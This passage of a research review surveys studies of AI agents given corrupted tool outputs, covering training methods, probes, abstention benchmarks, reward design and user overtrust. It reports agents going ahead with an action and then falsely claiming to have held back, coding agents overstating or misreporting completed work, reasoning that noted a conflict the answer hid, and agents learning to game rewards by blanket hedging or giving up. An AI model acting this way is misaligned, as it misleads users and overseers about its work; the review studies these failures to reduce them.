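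The written aid helped the untrained model far more than training did. Part of this advantage might be hard to reproduce in practice, because the memory updated its estimates after every test task based on whether the benchmark marked it a success. A deployed agent often doesn't learn whether it succeeded. This matters most for silent faults, where the agent may believe it succeeded.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report that the memory helped most with several kinds of explicit service error. The extra gain from training was larger for login errors, changed data formats and factual errors in tool outputs. The last result is some evidence that reward can teach agents to cope with plausible wrong values when the environment lets them try again or look elsewhere. On tasks where every route was blocked, agents got no reward for stopping correctly. The team left this reward out because it might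 teach agents to give up too soon, and its test of task success doesn't cover these tasks.

### Four training methods on doctored searches

Yang and colleagues tested several training methods on a fault that is always silent. They trained models on factual questions with artificial search results, some corrupted, then tested them on the 418 search questions from their main experiment. All the methods aimed to make models keep using correct results while resisting wrong ones, but they used different training material.

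| Method | Training data | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean runs | 194 successful runs with correct results | Imitating the runs |
| Fine-tuning with recoveries | The same runs, plus 64 in which Qwen3-30B resisted a wrong result | Imitating the runs |
| DPO | 327 pairs of responses to the same corrupted result | The response that resists over the one that adopts |
| GRPO | 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted result | A correct final answer |

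In GRPO, the model wrote four continuations of at most 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) after each fixed search result. A quarter of the corrupted results contained a plausible wrong answer, a quarter an unrelated one and a quarter an invented one. In the last quarter, one of the five search hits gave the plausible wrong answer and the other four gave the right one.

The next table shows accuracy on the test with correct results and adoption on the test with corrupted ones. The first row for each model gives the starting level, and the other rows give the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

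| Model | Training | Accuracy | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| | Clean runs | −1.2 (−4.1 to +1.7) | −1.2 (−5.1 to +2.5) |
| | With recoveries | −2.2 (−5.0 to +0.7) | −4.5 (−8.1 to −0.8) |
| | DPO | −1.7 (−4.5 to +1.2) | −4.8 (−8.8 to −0.6) |
| | GRPO | −0.7 (−3.3 to +1.7) | −2.5 (−6.0 to +1.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| | Clean runs | −11.0 (−14.8 to −7.2) | +12.1 (+7.1 to +17.3) |
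| | With recoveries | −8.9 (−12.4 to −5.5) | +9.7 (+4.6 to +14.9) |
| | DPO | −0.7 (−3.1 to +1.7) | −1.4 (−5.9 to +3.2) |
| | GRPO | +0.2 (−2.2 to +2.6) | +2.4 (−1.6 to +6.6) |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| | Clean runs | −7.2 (−10.5 to −3.8) | −6.1 (−11.3 to −0.7) |
| | With recoveries | −3.6 (−6.5 to −0.7) | +4.4 (−0.5 to +9.4) |
| | DPO | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.0) | −1.1 (−3.2 to +0.8) |
| | GRPO | 0.0 (−0.7 to +0.7) | +0.8 (−0.9 to +2.6) |

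DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models, but the reduction was clearly distinguishable from zero only for Qwen3-30B. The verify prompt, which involves no training, lowered adoption on average across six models by about as much as DPO did for Qwen3-30B. GRPO left accuracy intact but had no measurable effect on adoption.

Fine-tuning did the most harm. After imitating clean runs, GPT-OSS-20B adopted wrong answers 12 points more often, possibly because runs with reliable tools teach a model to trust them. But Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong answers less often, so this can't fully explain the results. Compared with clean runs alone, adding the recoveries lowered adoption of wrong answers by 2 to 3 points in Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B but raised it by about 10 in Gemma-4-31B. All three models imitated the same runs, which a Qwen model had written, and fine-tuning harmed Qwen3-30B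 the least. The other two had to imitate the style of a model from another family, which may have weakened their search skills.

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probability a teacher model would have given each token. They trained three versions of Gemma-4-12B, with corrupted results in 10%, 25% and 80% of the training material. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to 71.8%, 73.0% and 58.6%. Adoption rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The trained versions encountered the planted answer in only 91 to 180 of the 418 test runs, down from 359, probably because they searched less, which avoids the tool's errors but doesn't solve the problem.

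### What the model represents and what it does

Yang and colleagues tested whether the results were weak because the models cannot tell a corrupted tool output from a correct one. They examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads text, just after the code tool had returned an output. They fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate corrupted outputs from correct ones, using only outputs that the model went on to accept. Given one of each, the probe ranked the corrupted output as more suspect at least 99% of the time in all three models.

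The models' activations thus contain information about the fault even in runs where the answer uses the wrong value. This doesn't show that the models can use this information. Some of the altered results were off by as much as a factor of a hundred, and a probe can detect features of such numbers that don't affect the model's answer.

The team tested this with activation steering. They computed the average difference between the model's activations after altered results and after correct ones, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it was writing. If the difference represents suspicion, adding it should make the model more sceptical. The table gives results on 100 new arithmetic problems.

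| Model | Strength | Adoption of altered results | Accuracy, altered results | Accuracy, correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | +1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

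Mild steering helped Qwen3-30B, lowering adoption by 13 points and raising accuracy by 6. Strong steering nearly eliminated adoption, but only because the model could hardly answer anything. In Gemma-4-31B, mild steering reduced accuracy. Steering it in the opposite direction at a strength of 0.5 doubled accuracy to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that the direction simply represents suspicion. With 100 problems per setting, differences of a few points may be chance. Steering might become useful with careful tuning for each model, but so far it mainly shows that lower adoption and better answers can each occur without the other.

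### Why one environment helped and another did not

NoisyAgent's training raised success under noise in every domain, while GRPO training on doctored search results changed almost nothing. Both used a group-relative reward and mixed correct and faulty tool outputs, but the conditions for learning were otherwise very different.

| | NoisyAgent | GRPO on doctored searches |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in training | Errors, truncated, misleading and padded returns, and difficult users | Wrong answers written into search results |
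| Measure | Tasks completed | Exposed runs that give the wrong answer |
| Attempts per task | 32 or 64 complete runs | Four short continuations |
| Way to the right answer | Further calls in a live environment | The model's memory, or other hits in a quarter of corrupted cases |

The last difference may be the most important. NoisyAgent alters a random subset of returns, so an agent that repeats a call will often get a clean reply. In three quarters of the corrupted training cases with doctored searches, searching again could not get a clean reply. In those cases, if the model didn't already know the answer, all four continuations failed and the group gave no training signal. If it did know, training could reward it for ignoring the search result, but hardly for checking it. In the test, too, an agent that had learned to check by searching again would only have found the planted answer again.

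Using fewer attempts per question makes the problem worse. If a model has a 20% chance of answering each corrupted question correctly, all the attempts in a group of four will fail 41% of the time. That falls to 17% for a group of eight and almost zero for a group of 32. Chen, Cai and colleagues give two different batch sizes, but even with the smaller one, 100 training steps would require about 51,000 complete runs if each step uses new runs. Yang and colleagues generated about 3,600 continuations and trained only a small set of added weights, and they limit their conclusion to the scales they tested.

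The two studies also measure different things, so the gap between their results shouldn't be attributed to scale and opportunity alone. An agent that learns to keep going after an error message completes more tasks without becoming more suspicious of a plausible number. NoisyAgent's gains are therefore compatible with an unchanged adoption rate, and the drop in its tool calls gives no sign of extra checking. The doctored-search experiment doesn't report how often the trained models answered correctly when the results were corrupted, so it might miss a benefit that a completion score would show.

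The Bench2Robust results fall somewhere in between. Its agents worked in a live environment where faults could clear and other tools might be available. They met silent faults as well as errors, and training gave a moderate gain. But that gain is also measured in completed tasks, mostly after explicit errors, judging by the number of fault types in the environment. Settling the question would require an experiment that trains on plausible wrong values alone, gives the agent a second source that doesn't share the fault, allows enough complete runs for the agent to discover that source, and records adoption as well as completion.

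## Telling the user about a conflict

Some conflicts remain after an agent has made every check it can. Suppose the agent in the sales query asks for a count and gets 2,400, but each request for the missing orders returns the same 1,000 rows. The agent cannot work out the total, but it can still tell the manager what went wrong so that nobody enters $410,000 in the quarterly accounts.

### What an adequate report contains

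The agent could end this run in at least three ways.

| Report | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Silent | The northern region sold $410,000 in the third quarter. |
| Hedged | The northern region sold about $410,000 in the third quarter. The data may be incomplete, so please verify important figures. |
| Adequate | I could not get the full total. The database counts 2,400 orders for the quarter but gave me only 1,000, the last dated 8 August. I asked for the rest twice and got the same 1,000 rows. Those orders add up to $410,000. I don't know what the other 1,400 are worth. |

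An agent discloses a conflict adequately if it tells the user what disagrees, what it checked, what is still unresolved, and what the answer is based on. The manager learns from the last report that the count doesn't match the table, that the agent tried again, that 1,400 orders are missing, and that the $410,000 comes from orders up to 8 August. The manager can then ask a colleague for a full export, or use the figure only for the weeks it covers.

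The hedged report is accurate and mentions the right problem. But the agent could attach the same warning to a correct total, so the manager can't tell whether this figure is less reliable than the others. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 answers are wrong. If the agent warns about 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, 64% of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. If it warns about everything, 10% of the answers with a warning are wrong, which is the same as its overall error rate, so the warnings don't help the user find the wrong answers. As with checks, a warning is informative only if it is more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one.

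An agent can provide part of an adequate report even when it has noticed nothing wrong. An agent that never suspected a page limit could still write that it added up 1,000 orders dated 1 July to 8 August, and the manager might notice that some orders are missing. Stating which data an answer is based on therefore offers some protection against partial data, the fault that agents most often miss. It would not help in Tao and Yin's example of a revenue figure attached to the wrong store, because the data described would look correct.

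A conflict that the agent has resolved needs much less explanation. If it had fetched all 2,400 orders, the manager would hardly need to hear about the page limit. Reporting every harmless discrepancy would also make the serious ones harder to find.

### What agents notice and leave out

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents warned the user when their final answer used a corrupted value. Across the search and code tools, including the runs with implausible values, 1,085 of 25,659 such answers (4.2%) contained a warning that the tool might be unreliable. One model, Muse Glimmer, wrote 727 of these warnings, all in search, where it warned in 53.3% of its answers. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash warned in about 10% of cases with either tool, while the four GPT models together warned in 6 of 9,309.

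These rates leave out some of the most open answers, because the team did not count a search answer as adopting the planted value if it gave both that value and the correct one without choosing between them. The pooled rate also combines the verdicts of two models, one for each tool. Neither detail comes close to explaining why nearly all the models warned so rarely.

Many of these agents noticed something they could have reported. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when returns were corrupted than when they were correct. The models' reasoning is more direct evidence. The table covers runs in which that reasoning was readable and the final answer used a plausible wrong value.

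| Model | Tool | Runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | Search | 731 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | Search | 670 | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Search | 418 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Search | 445 | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | Search | 116 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Search | 43 | 62.8% | 0.0% |
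| Qwen3-30B-Think | Code | 355 | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | Code | 173 | 96.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Code | 368 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Code | 499 | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Only the Qwen models expose their full reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models provide summaries, which may leave out doubts mentioned only briefly, so their lower rates don't show that they detected conflicts less often. Few Gemini runs had even a readable summary: 43 of 519 search runs for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and eight code runs for the two Gemini models combined.

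The Qwen figures may be somewhat too high, because the model that labelled the reasoning counted any remark that a return was suspicious or inconsistent, including remarks about rounding or formatting. On 394 search runs, its labels agreed with those of human readers in 87.8% of cases, and its errors were mostly labelling a conflict where the readers found none. Mentions of the correct value are less open to this doubt. Qwen3-30B-Think's reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% of its 355 code runs, but none of the 355 answers warned the user.

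The study doesn't establish why the models rarely warned the user. In the code task, they were asked for a number on a final line, which may have discouraged explanations, but warnings were also rare in search. The answers available to an agent may matter too. Dip and colleagues found that permission to answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference when combined with a failed consistency check.

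### Conflicting instructions

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, found even less disclosure when two sets of instructions conflicted, one from the agent's memory of the user and the other from a "skill", a written procedure supplied by the developer. In one scenario, the memory records that the user always deploys software to api.legacy.com, while the skill requires api.v2.com. The user just asks the agent to start the deployment. Neither source outranks the other, so Pandey recorded only which one the agent followed and whether it mentioned the conflict, without scoring the choice as right or wrong.

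Three open-weight models attempted 52 such scenarios three times under each of three arrangements of the instructions. In the 1,383 completed runs, the models disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89.0%, named or explained it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask the user in 5.9%.

Most of the runs that did not mention the conflict contained no text. In 876 runs, the model output only a tool call. In an ordinary agent loop, it would get another turn after the tool returned a result and could report the conflict then, so these runs provide little evidence about final reports. The 506 runs that contained text provide better evidence, and 70% of them did not mention the conflict.

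That rate of silence may be too high, although Pandey calls it a conservative lower bound. A program searched for particular wording, such as a request for confirmation, and classed everything else as silent, including any disclosure phrased in other words.

The third arrangement added a rule that the skill must take absolute precedence over the memory. With this rule, GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask in 11 of 53 runs with text, compared with 31 of 79 without it. The model also became much more likely to take actions that the user's memory prohibited, such as migrating a database without approval. When the skill and the memory disagreed about permission, it followed the skill in 28% of runs without the rule and 90% with it. A developer who writes such a rule to settle trivial disagreements about formatting might also lose warnings about much more serious conflicts.

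A similar rule for tools, such as "always trust the database over the user", might have the same effect. Pandey's experiment can't confirm this, because it includes no conflicting tool outputs and its models are fairly small or old. It does show that an instruction about how to resolve conflicts can change how often an agent reports them.

### Stopping when the evidence conflicts

A warning in the final report sometimes comes too late, because the agent has already sent the payment or cancelled the flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop in time. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task changes a single detail that makes acting wrong or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

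In one group of tasks, the agent finds conflicting evidence. For example, a user wants a briefing based on a slide deck that should be the approved 2024 draft of some privacy legislation, and asks the agent to confirm the version against a registry. In the altered task, the file's metadata lists the version as 2024, but the registry lists it as 2025. The agent can't tell from this which record is wrong.

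For tasks that change something, such as creating a file or sending an email, a program inspects the agent's tool calls to see whether it took the critical action. A language model then judges whether the agent refuses or asks a question in its final message. For tasks that only require information, the score depends only on the message.

The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

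Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight scenarios. Models averaged 28% on it, and the best score was 40.0%, from Opus 4.7. They averaged about 56% when a tool failed during the run.

Some of that gap could come from agents failing the version in which they should act. The next table therefore counts only the pairs in which the agent got that version right, and shows how often the agent also abstained in the altered version.

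| Model | A tool fails | The evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 40.0% |

All 17 models abstained more reliably when a tool failed than when evidence conflicted. One likely reason is that a failed tool can leave the agent without something it needs, while an agent with two conflicting records can pick one and continue. The individual scores are imprecise because each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted every task once, but the direction is the same for every model.

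Liu and colleagues found that in the three scenarios where the problem emerges during the run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Some agents mentioned a problem and then ignored it. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

The benchmark separates what agents did from what they told the user. These are the results for all the altered tasks.

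| Outcome | What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | Held back | Refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | Held back | Did not refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Went ahead | Did not refuse or ask | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Went ahead | Claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An agent that abstains implicitly avoids the harmful action but doesn't tell the user that the task is unfinished. Post-hoc abstention is rarer, but it is worse because the agent takes the action and then denies it, so the user has no reason to undo it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 abstained post hoc in 10.1% and 8.6% of the altered tasks that involved an action.

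Skill at ordinary tasks did not carry over to abstaining. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act, but correctly abstained in only 59.1% of the altered ones. A model that got one version of a task right was, if anything, slightly less likely to get the other right. Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

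AgentAbstain doesn't accept an action accompanied by a caveat. An agent that wrote the briefing and stated at the top that the registry lists another version would therefore fail, even if the disclosure was adequate. That rule is right for a bank transfer, but a user can easily correct a draft briefing, so many people would prefer the draft with the caveat to a refusal.

### Training a model to admit failure

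Reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide problems. If a grader can't detect a fabricated answer, the model gets the same reward for fabricating as for succeeding, and none for admitting the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this risk and an attempt to counter it. All the results in the card are self-reported.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. Others lacked an essential input, such as the image the user was asking about. A third group needed tools that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes, because earlier models had invented information when their tools were unreliable.

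The card compares the trained model with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The last row shows the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, so higher is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Web questions with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
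| Unanswerable questions (abstention) | 44% | 53% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in much more than this training, so the table can't show how much the new reward contributed. The programming, browsing and missing-image tests also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was only nine percentage points on the unanswerable questions, which come from the public benchmark AbstentionBench.

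OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. By this measure, deception fell in everyday use, though by much less in absolute terms than in the tests built to provoke it.

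Disabled tools and error codes are loud failures, so this training, like recovery examples built on error messages, doesn't cover silent ones. OpenAI defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition excludes silent failures that the model doesn't notice, so an agent that reports $410,000 as the total because it believes that figure has not deceived anyone. The Qwen runs in which the reasoning contained the right number but the answer gave the wrong one come much closer to meeting the definition.

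The results from AgentAbstain fit this distinction. GPT-5 abstained every time a tool failed in the pairs where it could do the task, but only 37.7% of the time when evidence conflicted. GPT-4o, which predates this training, shows a similar gap, so the training may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models released after GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and found warnings in only 3 of 4,161 answers that used a corrupted value. OpenAI may have trained these models differently from GPT-5 Thinking, but the result doesn't suggest that honesty about broken tools extends to returns that are plausible but wrong.

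OpenAI's later figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the fall from 61% to 11% continued. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some categories of deceptive behaviour and worse in others. It appeared to fabricate facts more often, although OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details from conversations caused some of the increase. When OpenAI replayed its employees' programming sessions with simulated tool replies, GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, nearly all of it minor. For example, it treated existing work as its own more often.

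*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's own results by the analyst firm Futurum, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment. An agent that claims to have run a test when it didn't is misreporting its tool use, but an agent can avoid doing this without noticing or reporting that two tool outputs disagree.

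### How an agent could earn the reward by hedging

Rewarding an agent for honestly admitting failure can teach it to give up, if giving up scores higher than trying. Suppose half the training tasks are impossible, and the agent would succeed at 80% of the others. It earns 1 for completing a task or for admitting failure on an impossible one, and 0 otherwise. If it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, always trying earns 0.40 on average and always giving up earns 0.50, so training would favour an agent that never tries. If only 10% of the tasks are impossible, always trying earns 0.72 and always giving up earns 0.10, so the same reward would favour an agent that always tries.

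An agent that could tell possible tasks from impossible ones would earn 0.90 in the first mixture and 0.82 in the second. The reward therefore favours making this distinction, but treating every task the same way may be easier to learn. OpenAI's account of the training gives neither the share of impossible tasks nor the rate at which GPT-5 Thinking gives up on possible ones. The AbstentionBench figure doesn't show whether the model makes the distinction, because it counts only unanswerable questions, and a model that refused every question would score 100%.

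Another approach is to reward the report itself. Developers could train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, to prefer answers that handle conflicts well. Suppose it adds a bonus *b* for warning about a real conflict and deducts a penalty *c* for warning when there is none. An agent that thinks a conflict has probability *p* gains on average from a warning if

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

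If false warnings carry no penalty, a warning raises the agent's expected reward whenever the agent thinks a conflict is possible, so it should attach one to almost every answer. If the penalty *c* equals the bonus *b*, the agent should warn only when a conflict is more likely than not. When missing a conflict is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can set *b* to four times *c*, which makes the agent warn when the probability of a conflict is above 20%. The developer can choose the threshold this way as long as training also includes correct tool outputs.

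The reward model's input must also include more than the final answer. Otherwise an agent could invent a convincing disagreement, or claim to have repeated a search that it never ran. Liu and colleagues' results show that false reports are a practical concern. In 115 runs, the agent went ahead but claimed in its final message that it had held back, and the comparison with the record of tool calls caught 98 of these. A reward for adequate disclosure could use the same kind of record to confirm that the two returns exist, that they disagree and that the agent made the checks it describes. General advice to "verify important figures" would then receive no reward, because it doesn't identify a conflict.

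Calibration rewards ask for a number instead. The agent gives its answer along with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the grader compares *q* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common penalty is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)². If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

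The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the agent does best by reporting *q* = *p*, its honest confidence. For example, if the agent is right half the time when it receives exactly 1,000 rows, its average penalty is 0.4525 if it reports 95% confidence and 0.25 if it reports 50%.

If this is the only reward, the agent can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer fixes this. An agent that has probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence then receives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so giving a wrong answer on purpose no longer maximizes the reward.

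Blanket hedging can also look good on some measures of calibration. If 70% of an agent's answers are right, it can report 70% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated on average, but the user won't know which answers to doubt. The Brier score, where lower is better, does penalize this. An agent that always reports 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one that reports 95% on its right answers and 5% on its wrong ones scores 0.0025. But an agent with no evidence of a fault can't do better than reporting 70% every time.

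Even a well-chosen confidence score is not enough disclosure on its own. If the agent reported 40% confidence, the sales manager would know to be careful, but not that 1,400 orders are missing or that a full export would solve the problem. Lower confidence also doesn't stop an agent from giving a wrong answer, as Dip and colleagues found with agents that had been warned.

To reduce the conflict between looking successful and being honest, Joglekar and colleagues propose that the model write a separate "confession" after its final answer, saying how well it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In the sales query, an agent might still report $410,000 to satisfy a careless grader, but it would lose no reward by confessing that it had received only 1,000 of 2,400 rows.

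A model could also hedge here by confessing to every fault it can think of, so the grader has to penalize false confessions as well as omissions. This again requires runs in which nothing went wrong. The user benefits only if the harness displays the confession or uses it to hold back the answer. The method seems best suited to failures like those of the Qwen models, whose reasoning often mentioned the conflict that their answers left out.

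## Whether reported conflicts reduce users' overtrust

The value of a reported conflict depends on what people do when they read it. If the sales manager skims past the agent's explanation of the 1,400 missing orders and copies the $410,000 figure, the quarterly accounts will be wrong even if the explanation is perfect. The value also depends on how people treat the agent's reports that carry no warning.

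### Overtrust and low trust

A person overtrusts an agent when they follow its wrong outputs. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action researchers can observe. Most experiments on overtrust therefore count how often people follow a wrong answer.

Making people trust an agent less in general would reduce the number of wrong outputs they follow, but it would also make them reject many right ones. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are right, and users follow 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. They follow 720 right outputs and 80 wrong ones. If an alarming banner cuts both rates to 50%, they follow 30 fewer wrong outputs but also 270 fewer right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the rejection of correct outputs underreliance, and notes that it can do as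 much harm as overreliance. A good warning reduces reliance on wrong outputs without reducing reliance on right ones, so a test of a warning has to measure both.

### How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the wrong answer that first comes to mind to others, each with a short explanation.

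In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give incorrect ones. Those with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its answers were faulty.

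The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is clearer evidence of harm. That drop probably understates the effect on people who asked for advice, because it includes puzzles that people answered without opening the chat.

A later experiment with 450 participants shows that people can become more selective about the advice they follow. Roughly half earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). A good warning should produce the same pattern, but the experiment changed payment and feedback together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

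*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) varied feedback separately from accuracy. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the one that had always been wrong. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

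An agent's user often gets no such feedback. The sales manager may not learn the true total for months, if ever, so a run of plausible but wrong figures would do little to make the manager more careful.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice affects that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could leave any unanswered. The team chose questions that its model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so the advice was rarely worth following.

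Some participants in the last three experiments earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No payments: without AI | No payments: with AI | Payments: without AI | Payments: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
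| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Payments made people somewhat more cautious, but those with AI advice still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

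The advice was deliberately wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when advice is usually right. IBM Think reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed and that the experiments did not test uncertainty labels, source links or competing answers.

Both this study and the one by Shaw and Nave concern a chatbot's advice on puzzles or trivia, not an agent's report on work it has done. This difference could make overtrust more or less likely. A manager who delegates a sales query usually wants to avoid adding up the orders, so they have no total of their own to compare with the agent's. But the manager is also responsible for the accounts and knows roughly what a normal quarter looks like.

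The results suggest that an agent that withholds an unsupported number may protect people better than one that gives the number with a caveat. People who saw no AI answer were much more willing to admit they didn't know. Dip and colleagues found something similar in agents, which made fewer errors when the harness removed a suspect count than when it left the count visible. No one seems to have compared how people respond to the two kinds of report.

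### Reports that claim too much

An agent's final report may be inaccurate even if every tool worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from real programming sessions with the record of what the agent had done. It counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted or didn't support it. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

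The team separately analysed 339 claims that the agent had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In 56 claims, it had cited a real edit, operation or check as proof of a broader outcome, as with the plugin test in the table below. Other kinds of inaccurate claim sometimes appeared alongside real work too, as in the table's other two cases.

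| What the agent really did | What it reported | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Started a plugin in isolation, with a mock client, in 19 milliseconds | The plugin should start normally | It hung when the user tried it |
| Merged changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result | "Done" | It had pushed to the wrong repository |
| Pushed a fix and saw a healthy status | The fix was deployed and healthy | The status belonged to the older version |

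These reports are hard to doubt because the tests and status checks in them are genuine, but they support a narrower claim than the one the user cares about.

Correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The team doesn't treat this as proof that users lost trust, since broken software is annoying however the agent describes it.

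The sample comes from public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, so the 37.2% may not apply to company software. The challenged claims also exclude every false claim that users believed, and those are the cases where overtrust causes harm.

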